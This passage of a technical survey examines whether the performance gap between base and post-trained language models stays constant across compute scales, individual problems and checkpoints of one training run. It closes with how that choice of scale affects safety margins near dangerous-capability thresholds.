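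A constant shift in loss is also different from a constant CEG, because reducing loss by a fixed amount takes a larger multiple of compute as a model improves. Suppose 1.0 of the loss is irreducible and the rest falls in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the Transformer. Going from a loss of 1.9 to 1.7 would then take about 15 times the compute, and from 1.5 to 1.3 about 240 times. If fine-tuning always reduces loss by 0.2, its CEG rises steeply with scale.

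Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted accuracy against log compute. Above the threshold their curve is a straight line, so an upward shift is also a sideways shift by a constant multiple of compute, as explained in the section on the CEG. For example, if accuracy rises by 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 19.1-point gain is equivalent to 4.3 times as much compute. The two descriptions differ only where models still score at chance. All the newer models in the study had at least $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations of pretraining compute, so the study provides little evidence about whether the advantage persists in much smaller models. The paper's finding that the apparent thresholds fade as models train more on the task fits a sideways shift better than an upward one.

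Snell and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models scored slightly above the ordinary floor even before the skill appeared, probably because the models had learned which answers were common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6%. The researchers' predictions changed little when they allowed for this higher floor.

The sideways shift can help predict when base models will begin to succeed at a task, even when their current scores carry no information. A constant gap can't do this. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, then extrapolated to the handful of examples in a prompt. Using only 3-billion-weight models at or near the floor, they predicted the threshold for success to within 0.1 of loss on all four tasks they tried. The predictions worked for thresholds that took about four times as much compute to reach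 as those models used on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice as much on the other two tasks, which is a much shorter range than developers would like.

### Whether the base and enhanced curves are parallel

If base and enhanced scores both follow logistic curves in log compute, the log-odds gap between them is constant only if the curves have the same slope. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted the two curves separately in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used chain-of-thought prompting as the enhancement, which does not change the model's weights, so their results concern elicitation in general rather than post-training in particular.

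The researchers collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families. Because some families use compute more efficiently than others, they summarised each model's results on standard benchmarks with three numbers and converted these to the compute a Llama-2 model would need to do equally well. They fitted the curves on the 47 weaker models and checked the predictions on the 30 stronger ones.

On GSM8K, the fitted log-odds of a correct answer were

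$$1.09x - 4.77 \quad \text{without chain-of-thought, and} \quad 2.04x - 5.53 \quad \text{with it,}$$

where $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the equivalent compute. The shift is the difference between them, $0.95x - 0.76$, so it grows by 0.95 with every tenfold increase in compute. One slope is nearly twice the other, which rules out a constant log-odds shift.

The next table applies the curves to the compute of Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 70B, taking the unit of compute to be $10^{21}$ operations, as in the paper's lists of models:

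| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Score without chain-of-thought | 6.5% | 17.0% |
| Score with chain-of-thought | 16.7% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy difference | 10.3 points | 43.7 points |
| Success ratio | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Failure ratio | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Log-odds shift | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of log success rates | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| CEG | 9.5 | 71 |

None of these measures is constant. The success ratio changes least in this range, but a ratio of 3 is impossible for base scores above a third.

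Applying the gap measured on the smaller model to the larger one would have predicted a score below the fitted 61% on every scale. The prediction is 26% using the failure ratio, 27% using the accuracy difference, 32% using the ratio of log success rates, 37% using the log-odds shift or the CEG, and 44% using the success ratio. With older and newer base models, the error went in the opposite direction, so no general correction, such as adding a bit more for stronger models, would work for both comparisons.

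On BBH, where the researchers corrected each task's score for guessing, the slopes are closer together, at 1.26 without chain-of-thought and 1.62 with it. Between the compute of Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 70B, the log-odds shift rises from 0.5 to 0.9, about half its size on GSM8K. The CEG rises from 2.7 to 5.1, compared with 9.5 to 71 on GSM8K. The gap therefore differs between the two benchmarks in both units, and the difference in CEG grows with scale.

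One enhancement that Ruan and colleagues tested, majority voting over five answers, barely changed the slope on GSM8K, raising it from 2.04 to 2.19. At the compute of Llama-2 70B, voting adds 0.2 to the log-odds, or about 5 accuracy points. A roughly constant shift is therefore easier to find for a small refinement than for an enhancement that changes how the model solves the problem.

The fits also suggest that the base score alone isn't enough to predict the gain. The researchers expressed each curve as a weighted sum of scores on other benchmarks. Ten more MMLU points go with a rise of 0.15 in the log-odds of a correct GSM8K answer without chain-of-thought and 0.50 with it. Ten more HellaSwag points go with a rise of 0.12 without it and almost none with it. So two base models, one with broader knowledge and the other with better common sense, could have equal GSM8K scores without chain-of-thought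 but very different scores with it. These weights describe correlations among the models tested, so they don't prove that more knowledge causes a larger gain.

The exact slopes are uncertain. Ruan and colleagues report them without margins of error, and when they later tested the curves on newly released models, the predictions for scores without chain-of-thought were somewhat off. Pooling easy and hard questions can also make a constant shift appear to grow. But in the earlier example with a smooth spread of difficulty, pooling moved the apparent shift only from 1.2 to 1.4, so it probably can't explain a doubling.

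### Different problems for the same model

Gains also vary between problems within a benchmark. *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, discussed in the first section, covers 18 post-training runs on two base models with 1.5 billion weights each, using problems from mathematics competitions. The base models answered most problems 256 times and the post-trained models answered each one 64 times, so the success rates on individual problems are fairly precise.

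By the rank-order test, a gap that was constant across problems on any scale would leave their order unchanged. Apart from noise, the rank correlation between success rates before and after post-training would then be 1. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the two base models, the correlations with the average result of eight runs were:

| Base success rate | Problems | Correlation with post-trained success rate | Correlation with gain in points |
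|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 156 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10% to 50% | 192 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Over 50% | 543 | 0.90 | −0.79 |

The paper estimates from the agreement between runs that a perfect predictor of post-trained success would reach about 0.96 or 0.97. Noise in the base success rates lowers the attainable figure, most of all in the first row, where the rates fall in a narrow range. Noise can't explain the second row, because with 256 answers the standard error of a 30% success rate is about 3 points, which is small compared with a range of 40 points. Many problems must really have changed rank, which is evidence against a constant gap across individual problems, however the gap is expressed.

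The last column shows where each scale fits poorly. A constant gain in points implies no correlation with the base rate, which is nearly right for the first two groups and badly wrong for the third. A constant log-odds shift of ordinary size implies that gains rise with the base rate in the first group and fall in the third, but only the fall is clear in the data. A constant failure ratio fits somewhat better. It implies almost equal gains on problems the base model rarely solves, and gains that fall as the base rate rises on problems it usually solves. But it also implies falling gains in the middle group, where the correlation is slightly positive.

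A problem's gain also depends on the base model. On 152 problems, each of the two base models succeeded at least occasionally but no more than half the time. The two models' average gains on these problems had a correlation of only 0.25, even though separate runs on the same base model improved mostly the same problems. Another language model labelled each problem by topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and similar features, but these labels explained only 2% of the predictable variation in gains on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

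The size of the gain depended heavily on the post-training recipe. On 249 problems that the other base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rarely solved, the average gain ranged from 1.5 points for the weakest of ten post-trained versions to 7.6 for the strongest. An estimate of the gap based on one version could therefore be wrong by a factor of five for another.

Fixing format failures produced the most predictable part of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often failed to finish with a clearly marked final answer, and reinforcement learning corrected this. On all 395 problems that the base model rarely solved, 87% of the variation in a single run's gains was shared between runs. This share fell to 36% when the researchers excluded problems on which more than a quarter of the base model's attempts had no final answer. This fits METR's distinction between "spurious" and "real" failures and suggests measuring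 the two parts of a gap separately. A developer could count the base model's unfinished and unreadable answers, estimate how much post-training gains by fixing them, and apply that part of the gap to another recipe with more confidence than the rest.

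## Checkpoints of a single training run

The gap between base and post-trained performance is most likely to be constant across checkpoints of a single training run. These checkpoints share an architecture, a random seed and most of their data, so they can differ in fewer ways than models released a year apart.

### The 801-30B-A3B run

The fullest public record is the one in *No Second Run*. The model, 801-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The developers scored 23 checkpoints as base models on 22 benchmarks, then gave each one a light round of fine-tuning and scored the results on 13 benchmarks meant for post-trained models. Two stretches of the run stand out:

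| Training steps | Tokens seen | Average base score | Average fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123,000 | 4.1 trillion | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 210,000 | 7 trillion | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 243,000 | 8.1 trillion | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 345,000 | 11.5 trillion | 65.21 | 72.93 |

In the first stretch, the base score fell by 0.2 points while the fine-tuned score rose by 1.5. In the second, the base score rose by 0.6 and the fine-tuned score by 2.4. The developers call this "false stagnation", because someone watching only the base scores might have stopped the run or changed a recipe that was still working.

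Fine-tuning also changed the order of the checkpoints. The rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores was 0.796 for the 13 earlier checkpoints, which were trained on the fine-tuning mix for two passes, and 0.438 for the 10 later ones, which were trained on it for one. Of the 123 pairs within the two groups, 29 changed order. For example, the checkpoint at step 159,000 had the best base score in its group, 61.41, compared with 60.76 at step 210,000. After fine-tuning, it scored 66.22 and the later checkpoint scored 66.83.

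If these reversals are taken at face value, then under the rank-order test no increasing scale makes the gap constant. The CEG also fails here, because the base score did not rise between steps 123,000 and 210,000, although pretraining compute grew by a factor of 1.7. With a flat base curve, we can't work out how much more compute would match a higher score.

The number of training steps is a much better guide to the order. Its rank correlation with the fine-tuned score is 0.96 in both groups. That still doesn't make it easy to forecast the scores themselves, as a rough held-out test on the published figures shows. The table uses the seven earliest checkpoints of the first group to predict the other six, and the five earliest of the second group to predict the other five:

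| Forecast | Average error, first group | Average error, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Base score plus the average early difference | 1.0 points (all too low) | 1.4 points (all too low) |
| Fine-tuned score stays at its last measured value | 1.5 points (all too low) | 0.5 points (all too low) |
| Fine-tuned score keeps rising in a straight line with steps | 1.6 points (all too high) | 1.9 points (all too high) |

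The predictions from a constant log-odds shift and from the constant difference agree to within 0.1 points because the base scores cover a narrow range. Carrying over the gap was the best of the three methods in the first group, but in the second it did worse than ignoring the base scores. The errors are small in absolute terms, but the changes to be predicted were also small.

### How much weight the reversals can bear

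The most serious weakness is that the base and fine-tuned averages come from different benchmarks. Suppose the base benchmarks contain more trivia and the fine-tuned benchmarks more mathematics. If a checkpoint gets slightly worse at trivia and slightly better at mathematics, its base average can fall while its fine-tuned average rises, even if the gap on each benchmark stays constant.

Averaging could cause a reversal even if the benchmarks were the same. Suppose one checkpoint scores 60% and 1% on two benchmarks and another scores 50% and 10%, so the first has the higher average, 30.5% to 30%. If fine-tuning quadruples the odds of success on both benchmarks, the averages become 44.8% and 55.4%, and the second checkpoint leads. The rank-order test is conclusive only when applied to one benchmark at a time, but *No Second Run* lists only averages for the paired checkpoints.

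The developers also fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, with one random seed, and they warn against reading much into small differences between neighbouring checkpoints. All 14 reversals in the second group involve base scores less than half a point apart, so chance could account for many of them. Chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern. If fine-tuning added a lot of noise, the fine-tuned scores would not follow the number of steps so closely. Even if noise had hidden a true half-point rise in the base scores, a constant accuracy difference would imply a rise of only half a point after fine-tuning, not 1.5 or 2.4 points.

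The two groups can't be combined, because early checkpoints were worse at following instructions and the developers gave them twice as much fine-tuning. The pretraining data also changed between the groups. After step 210,000, the developers cut the share of web text from 48% to 23% and sampled more papers, books and question-answer pairs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer and older base models and found that training on questions and answers during pretraining can reduce the gain from fine-tuning. A gap measured before such a change may therefore no longer hold after it, even within one run.

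So this run gives suggestive evidence against a constant gap, but the evidence would be much stronger with scores for the same benchmark before and after fine-tuning.

### Changes of test format

A base model's score also depends on how the tester asks the question. The tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, show a few solved examples before the question, or simply ask it. In the training run of 801-30B-A3B, the same checkpoint could score very differently under these formats, and the ranking of the formats on HumanEval changed during training. The model's developers recommend testing each checkpoint in every available format and keeping the highest score on each benchmark.

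An invented example shows how a format can look like a change in the gap:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Base score, question only | 30% | 45% |
| Base score, with solved examples | 40% | 42% |
| Post-trained score | 60% | 65% |
| Gap, question only | 30 points | 20 points |
| Gap, with solved examples | 20 points | 23 points |
| Gap from the best base score | 20 points | 20 points |

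The later base model had learned to answer without examples, so post-training no longer had to teach it that. A developer who tested the models only without examples would wrongly conclude that post-training had become a third less effective.

Taking the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate performance, because the highest score is often high partly by luck. If three formats have the same true score and independent errors of 2 points each, the best of them will be 1.7 points too high on average. The bias disappears when one format is clearly ahead, so it can differ between checkpoints and create a small false trend. Choosing the format on one half of the questions and measuring the score on the other half avoids the bias.

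### Unfinished checkpoints and finished models

A checkpoint from the middle of a run has been trained on less data than the finished model, and its weights have also settled less. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, as a run nears its end.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured the effect with models of 1 billion weights. They trained one model to completion on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, then compared them with checkpoints at the same token counts from a run that went on to 160 billion. Every model received the same fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. The base column is an average over multiple-choice tests, and the other two give the share of easy competition problems that the fine-tuned model solved at least once in 16 attempts:

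| Model | Base score | MATH Level 1 after fine-tuning | MATH Level 2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, finished run | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens, finished run | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

A base curve drawn through the checkpoints of one run therefore lies below a curve drawn through separate finished runs. On the multiple-choice tests, the gap is only 0.3 points. Doubling the data raised the finished models' base score by about 3 points, so this gap corresponds to about 8% more data. A CEG that compares a finished post-trained model with mid-run base checkpoints would therefore be about 8% too high.

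The fine-tuned scores differ far more. At 40 billion tokens, the finished model solved nearly twice as many Level 1 problems as the checkpoint, although their base scores were almost equal. A developer who measures the gap on an unfinished checkpoint could badly underestimate how much the same post-training will improve the finished model. This also applies to 801-30B-A3B, whose developers compared 23 checkpoints, all from before the last 200 billion tokens, when the learning rate was still constant. One remedy would be to copy each checkpoint and train the copy briefly at a falling learning rate before testing it. This takes more compute, but every model compared would have gone through a learning-rate decay.

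The finished models in EvoLM also provide a small test of the reinforcement-learning part of the gap. All five models in the next table had the same extra pretraining on mathematics, the same fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over two sets of mathematics problems, with one attempt each:

| Weights and pretraining tokens | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gain in points | Log-odds shift |
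|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 80 billion tokens | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion, 80 billion tokens | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 | 0.47 |
| 1 billion, 160 billion tokens | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion, 320 billion tokens | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 | 0.43 |
| 4 billion, 160 billion tokens | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 | 0.31 |

Percentage points work well here. When each weaker model's gain is used in turn to predict the last row, the average error is 0.7 points assuming a constant difference and 2 points assuming a constant log-odds shift. But on four reasoning tests outside mathematics, the same five models gained between 1.7 and 4.4 points, even though they all scored between 24% and 28% before reinforcement learning. A simple function of the starting score can't explain that range, but some of the variation is probably noise.

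### More pretraining, lower fine-tuned scores

In the 801-30B-A3B run, fine-tuned scores improved while base scores stayed flat. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights. They took checkpoints from its pretraining run and fine-tuned each one on a set of example conversations, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaging three runs. Base scores rose throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored about 2 points lower on several standard benchmarks than the one with 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did no better than one with half as much pretraining.

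This is better evidence of a reversal than the 801-30B-A3B scores, because Springer and colleagues used some of the same benchmarks, such as ARC and HellaSwag, before and after fine-tuning. For those benchmarks and that recipe, no increasing transformation of the scores makes the gap constant.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the damage grew with the amount of pretraining. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can erase some of what the model learned. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, the extra damage outweighs the extra learning.

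The learning rate is a possible confounder here too, since it was different at each OLMo-1B checkpoint. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They saw the same decline when they fine-tuned these models with a large enough fixed learning rate. They did not see it in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The decline is therefore a risk for small models with very long training runs, and it may or may not occur in the largest models.

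Qi and colleagues also found diminishing returns, using separate finished runs. With majority voting over 16 answers, their fine-tuned 1-billion-weight models scored 8% on mathematics after 20 billion tokens of pretraining, 15% after 80 billion and 17% after 320 billion. On the tests outside mathematics, some scores fell beyond 160 billion tokens. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that chat models made from later checkpoints were about as good as one made from the final checkpoint, but that their behaviour depended more on the choice of fine-tuning dataset. A gap measured with one dataset may therefore become a worse guide to the gap with another as pretraining goes on.

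Early in a run, the gap measured after reinforcement learning can also depend on the random seed. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to successive checkpoints. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, this raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds produced no improvement, and the reported scores exclude those runs. A developer who tried one seed on an early checkpoint could therefore have measured a gap of about 16 points or no gap.

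Bansal and colleagues also changed the pretraining. A model with 4 billion weights had higher base scores on the MATH benchmark than the 1-billion-weight model, but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain substantially larger. Pretraining data can evidently affect the gap more than model size does, which makes checkpoints harder to compare when developers change the data mix during a run.

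Bansal and colleagues' results also limit the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can leave a model behind its base model when both get many attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts when they applied it directly to a base checkpoint, but after supervised fine-tuning it lowered that share while raising single-attempt accuracy. The sign of the gap at 32 attempts can therefore depend on the order of the training stages.

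### Fine-tuning every checkpoint briefly

A developer who doesn't trust an early gap can give each checkpoint a short round of fine-tuning that takes little compute, as the 801-30B-A3B developers did, and use the resulting score in place of the base score. This score already includes most of the improvement from fixing format and instruction-following. It doesn't include the further change from light fine-tuning to the full post-training recipe.

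That remaining step is much shorter. The researchers behind *Before They Can Solve* fine-tuned three base models on the same 16.8 billion tokens and tested them on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Released versions of the same models had gone through their own developers' full post-training:

| Base model | After light fine-tuning | Released version | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 28.5% | 38.8% | 10.3 points |
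| Nemotron-3-Super | 53.1% | 60.5% | 7.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 61.2% | 69.2% | 8.0 points |

Base models almost never complete these tasks, and ratios and log-odds are least reliable when scores are near zero. The choice of scale hardly matters for the gap that remains after light fine-tuning. Applying Nano's remaining gap to the Qwen model predicts 71.5% with either a constant difference or a constant log-odds shift, about 2 points above the released version's score. This is only one comparison, and the released scores may come from different test set-ups, but it suggests that measuring the gap from a lightly fine-tuned model is more useful than finding a better scale for the full gap.

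Results after brief fine-tuning can still mislead if the fine-tuning is too short. *No Second Run* compares 801-30B-A3B with an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a test of calling software functions. After 55 fine-tuning steps, the older model led by 40.0% to 31.3%. But 801-30B-A3B gained 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in fine-tuning, compared with 3.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and by step 3,485 it led by 48.7% to 46.3%. On a harder software benchmark, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero for the first 120 steps but reached 8.8% by step 1,922, so a developer who stopped at step 120 would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't do any of the tasks.

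The developers call this rate of improvement "learning aptitude". They fit the score as a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data:

$$s(N) = s_0 + k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the score at the first test, after $N_0$ steps, and $k$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. So far they have used it to compare different models, and they suggest checkpoints of a single run as the next application. Testing each checkpoint at two or three points during fine-tuning would show whether $k$ is changing, at little extra cost.

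It is less clear whether a ranking after supervised fine-tuning survives reinforcement learning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a base model given an extra stage of preparatory training scored 63.2% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning, compared with 61.2% for the original, and kept a lead of about two points or more through 20 steps of reinforcement learning. According to the paper, 20 steps are too few to measure any gain from reinforcement learning, so this is weak evidence that the ranking would last.

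### Predicting from other base-model signals

Another approach drops the benchmark's base score and looks for something else in the base model that predicts the post-trained result. *Before They Can Solve* tries this for coding agents, since base models can't operate the tools. The method starts from a successful attempt by a strong post-trained model:

1. Replay the attempt and run the task's tests after every change to the code.
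2. Find the first step after which the tests pass, called the decisive step.
3. Give the base model everything that came before this step, so that it doesn't have to find its own way there.
4. Measure how well the base model handles the decisive step.

The researchers measured this in three ways. They calculated the probability the base model gives to the action that worked. They also had the model pick that action from four options, three of which had failed the tests. Finally, they had it write several continuations and checked whether any passed.

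Across ten base models, the three measures, computed on attempts from a different benchmark, had rank correlations of 0.964, 0.867 and 0.951 with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The base models' HumanEval scores had a correlation of −0.394. With ten models, that figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but HumanEval was of no use for predicting the post-trained scores.

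These correlations are for rankings of ten models that come from several developers and differ enormously in size and quality. Checkpoints of one run are much more alike, so a signal that separates weak models from strong ones may not distinguish one checkpoint from the next. The 801-30B-A3B scores suggest this problem, since the rank correlation was 0.80 in the group whose base scores covered 2.7 points but 0.44 in the group whose scores covered only 1.2. The probes would need testing on successive checkpoints before anyone relied on them to compare checkpoints.

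You also can't tell from a ranking whether a model will score 45% or 55%. To predict the score, a developer would have to plot post-trained scores against probe scores for several already post-trained models, then read off the value for the new checkpoint. This method assumes that the new checkpoint will lie on the same curve, instead of assuming a constant gap. The curve can have any shape, which is an advantage, but drawing it requires several post-trained models.

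For mathematics, a simpler signal may be enough. Bansal and colleagues found that the share of problems a base checkpoint solved within a given number of attempts generally rose with its score after reinforcement learning. This makes sense if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens solutions the model already produces occasionally. In *Before They Can Solve*, however, a similar measure became less accurate on one set of tasks when the number of attempts rose from 16 to 32, because the best models were approaching the ceiling. In robotics, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that checkpoints with similar single-attempt success can differ after post-training, and that adding a measure of success over many attempts helps choose between them.

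### Margins near a safety threshold

An error in the scale matters most when a forecast triggers a decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a post-trained model can complete 50% of the tasks on a dangerous-capability test. An early checkpoint scored 5% as a base model and 20% after post-training. The developer now wants to know which base score should trigger the safeguards. The answer depends on what stays constant:

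| Constant quantity | Early value | Base score at which the post-trained model reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Success ratio | 4 | 12.5% |
| Log-odds shift | 1.56 | 17% |
| Ratio of log success rates | 0.54 | 28% |
| Accuracy difference | 15 points | 35% |
| Failure ratio | 0.84 | 41% |

If the developer assumes a constant difference and waits for a base score of 35%, but the log-odds shift is actually constant, the post-trained model will already score 72% when the developer adds safeguards. If the developer instead acts at a base score of 12.5% and the difference is constant, the post-trained model will score only 27.5% at that point. Acting too early wastes time and money, but it is usually the less serious error.

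The usual protection is a safety margin. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the developer would act once the predicted score reached 40% rather than 50%. In the example, this lowers the trigger from 35% to 25%, but under a constant log-odds shift the post-trained model would already score 61% at that point. A margin meant to cover ordinary measurement error may not cover the wrong choice of scale. The simplest way to cover both is to calculate the trigger on every scale that fits the existing measurements and use the lowest trigger.

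Setting a margin in points also assumes that forecasts miss by about the same number of points at every accuracy level. Ten points below a threshold of 50% is 0.4 lower in log-odds, but ten points below 95% is 1.2 lower, and ten points below 11% is 2.5 lower. If forecasting errors are roughly equal in log-odds, a 10-point margin is small for a threshold in the middle of the range and large for one near either end.

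A developer can instead set the margin in equivalent compute, acting when the model is within some factor, say four, of the pretraining compute at which it would cross the threshold. This suits developers who test at fixed multiples of compute, because the margin must at least cover the progress between tests. They can also directly include post-training improvements worth a known multiple of compute in the margin.

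*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that post-training improvements can be worth up to 5 to 20 times the training compute, though some of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues were far higher on particular benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. Counting fine-tuning compute would therefore hardly move a model towards a legal limit such as the $10^{25}$ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, even though fine-tuning could have the same effect as a much larger pretraining run.

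To convert such a factor into a score margin, the developer has to know how steeply scores rise with compute. Suppose the log-odds of success rise by 0.5 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. A factor of 20 then shifts the log-odds by 1.5, so a developer with a 50% threshold would act when the score reaches 18%. With a slope of 0.1, the developer would act at 43%. The base scores were flat between steps 123,000 and 210,000 of the 801-30B-A3B run, while the fine-tuned scores were still climbing. On such a stretch, a margin calculated from the base curve would be zero for any factor.

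Taking the slope from fine-tuned checkpoints is safer, but this slope can also change. In the 801-30B-A3B run, the average fine-tuned score rose 1.9 points per doubling of compute in the first stretch and 4.7 in the second. A fourfold compute margin would be about 4 points at the first rate and 9 at the second, so a developer who set the margin in points during the first stretch would have had too little protection in the second.

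Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds only as an initial filter and choosing a model's safeguards based on tests of its capabilities. Within a training run, a developer can similarly use a margin in compute to decide when to stop relying on forecasts and post-train a checkpoint properly. The developer can then use a margin in points, based on how far earlier forecasts fell short, to decide how close to the threshold the measured score may come.
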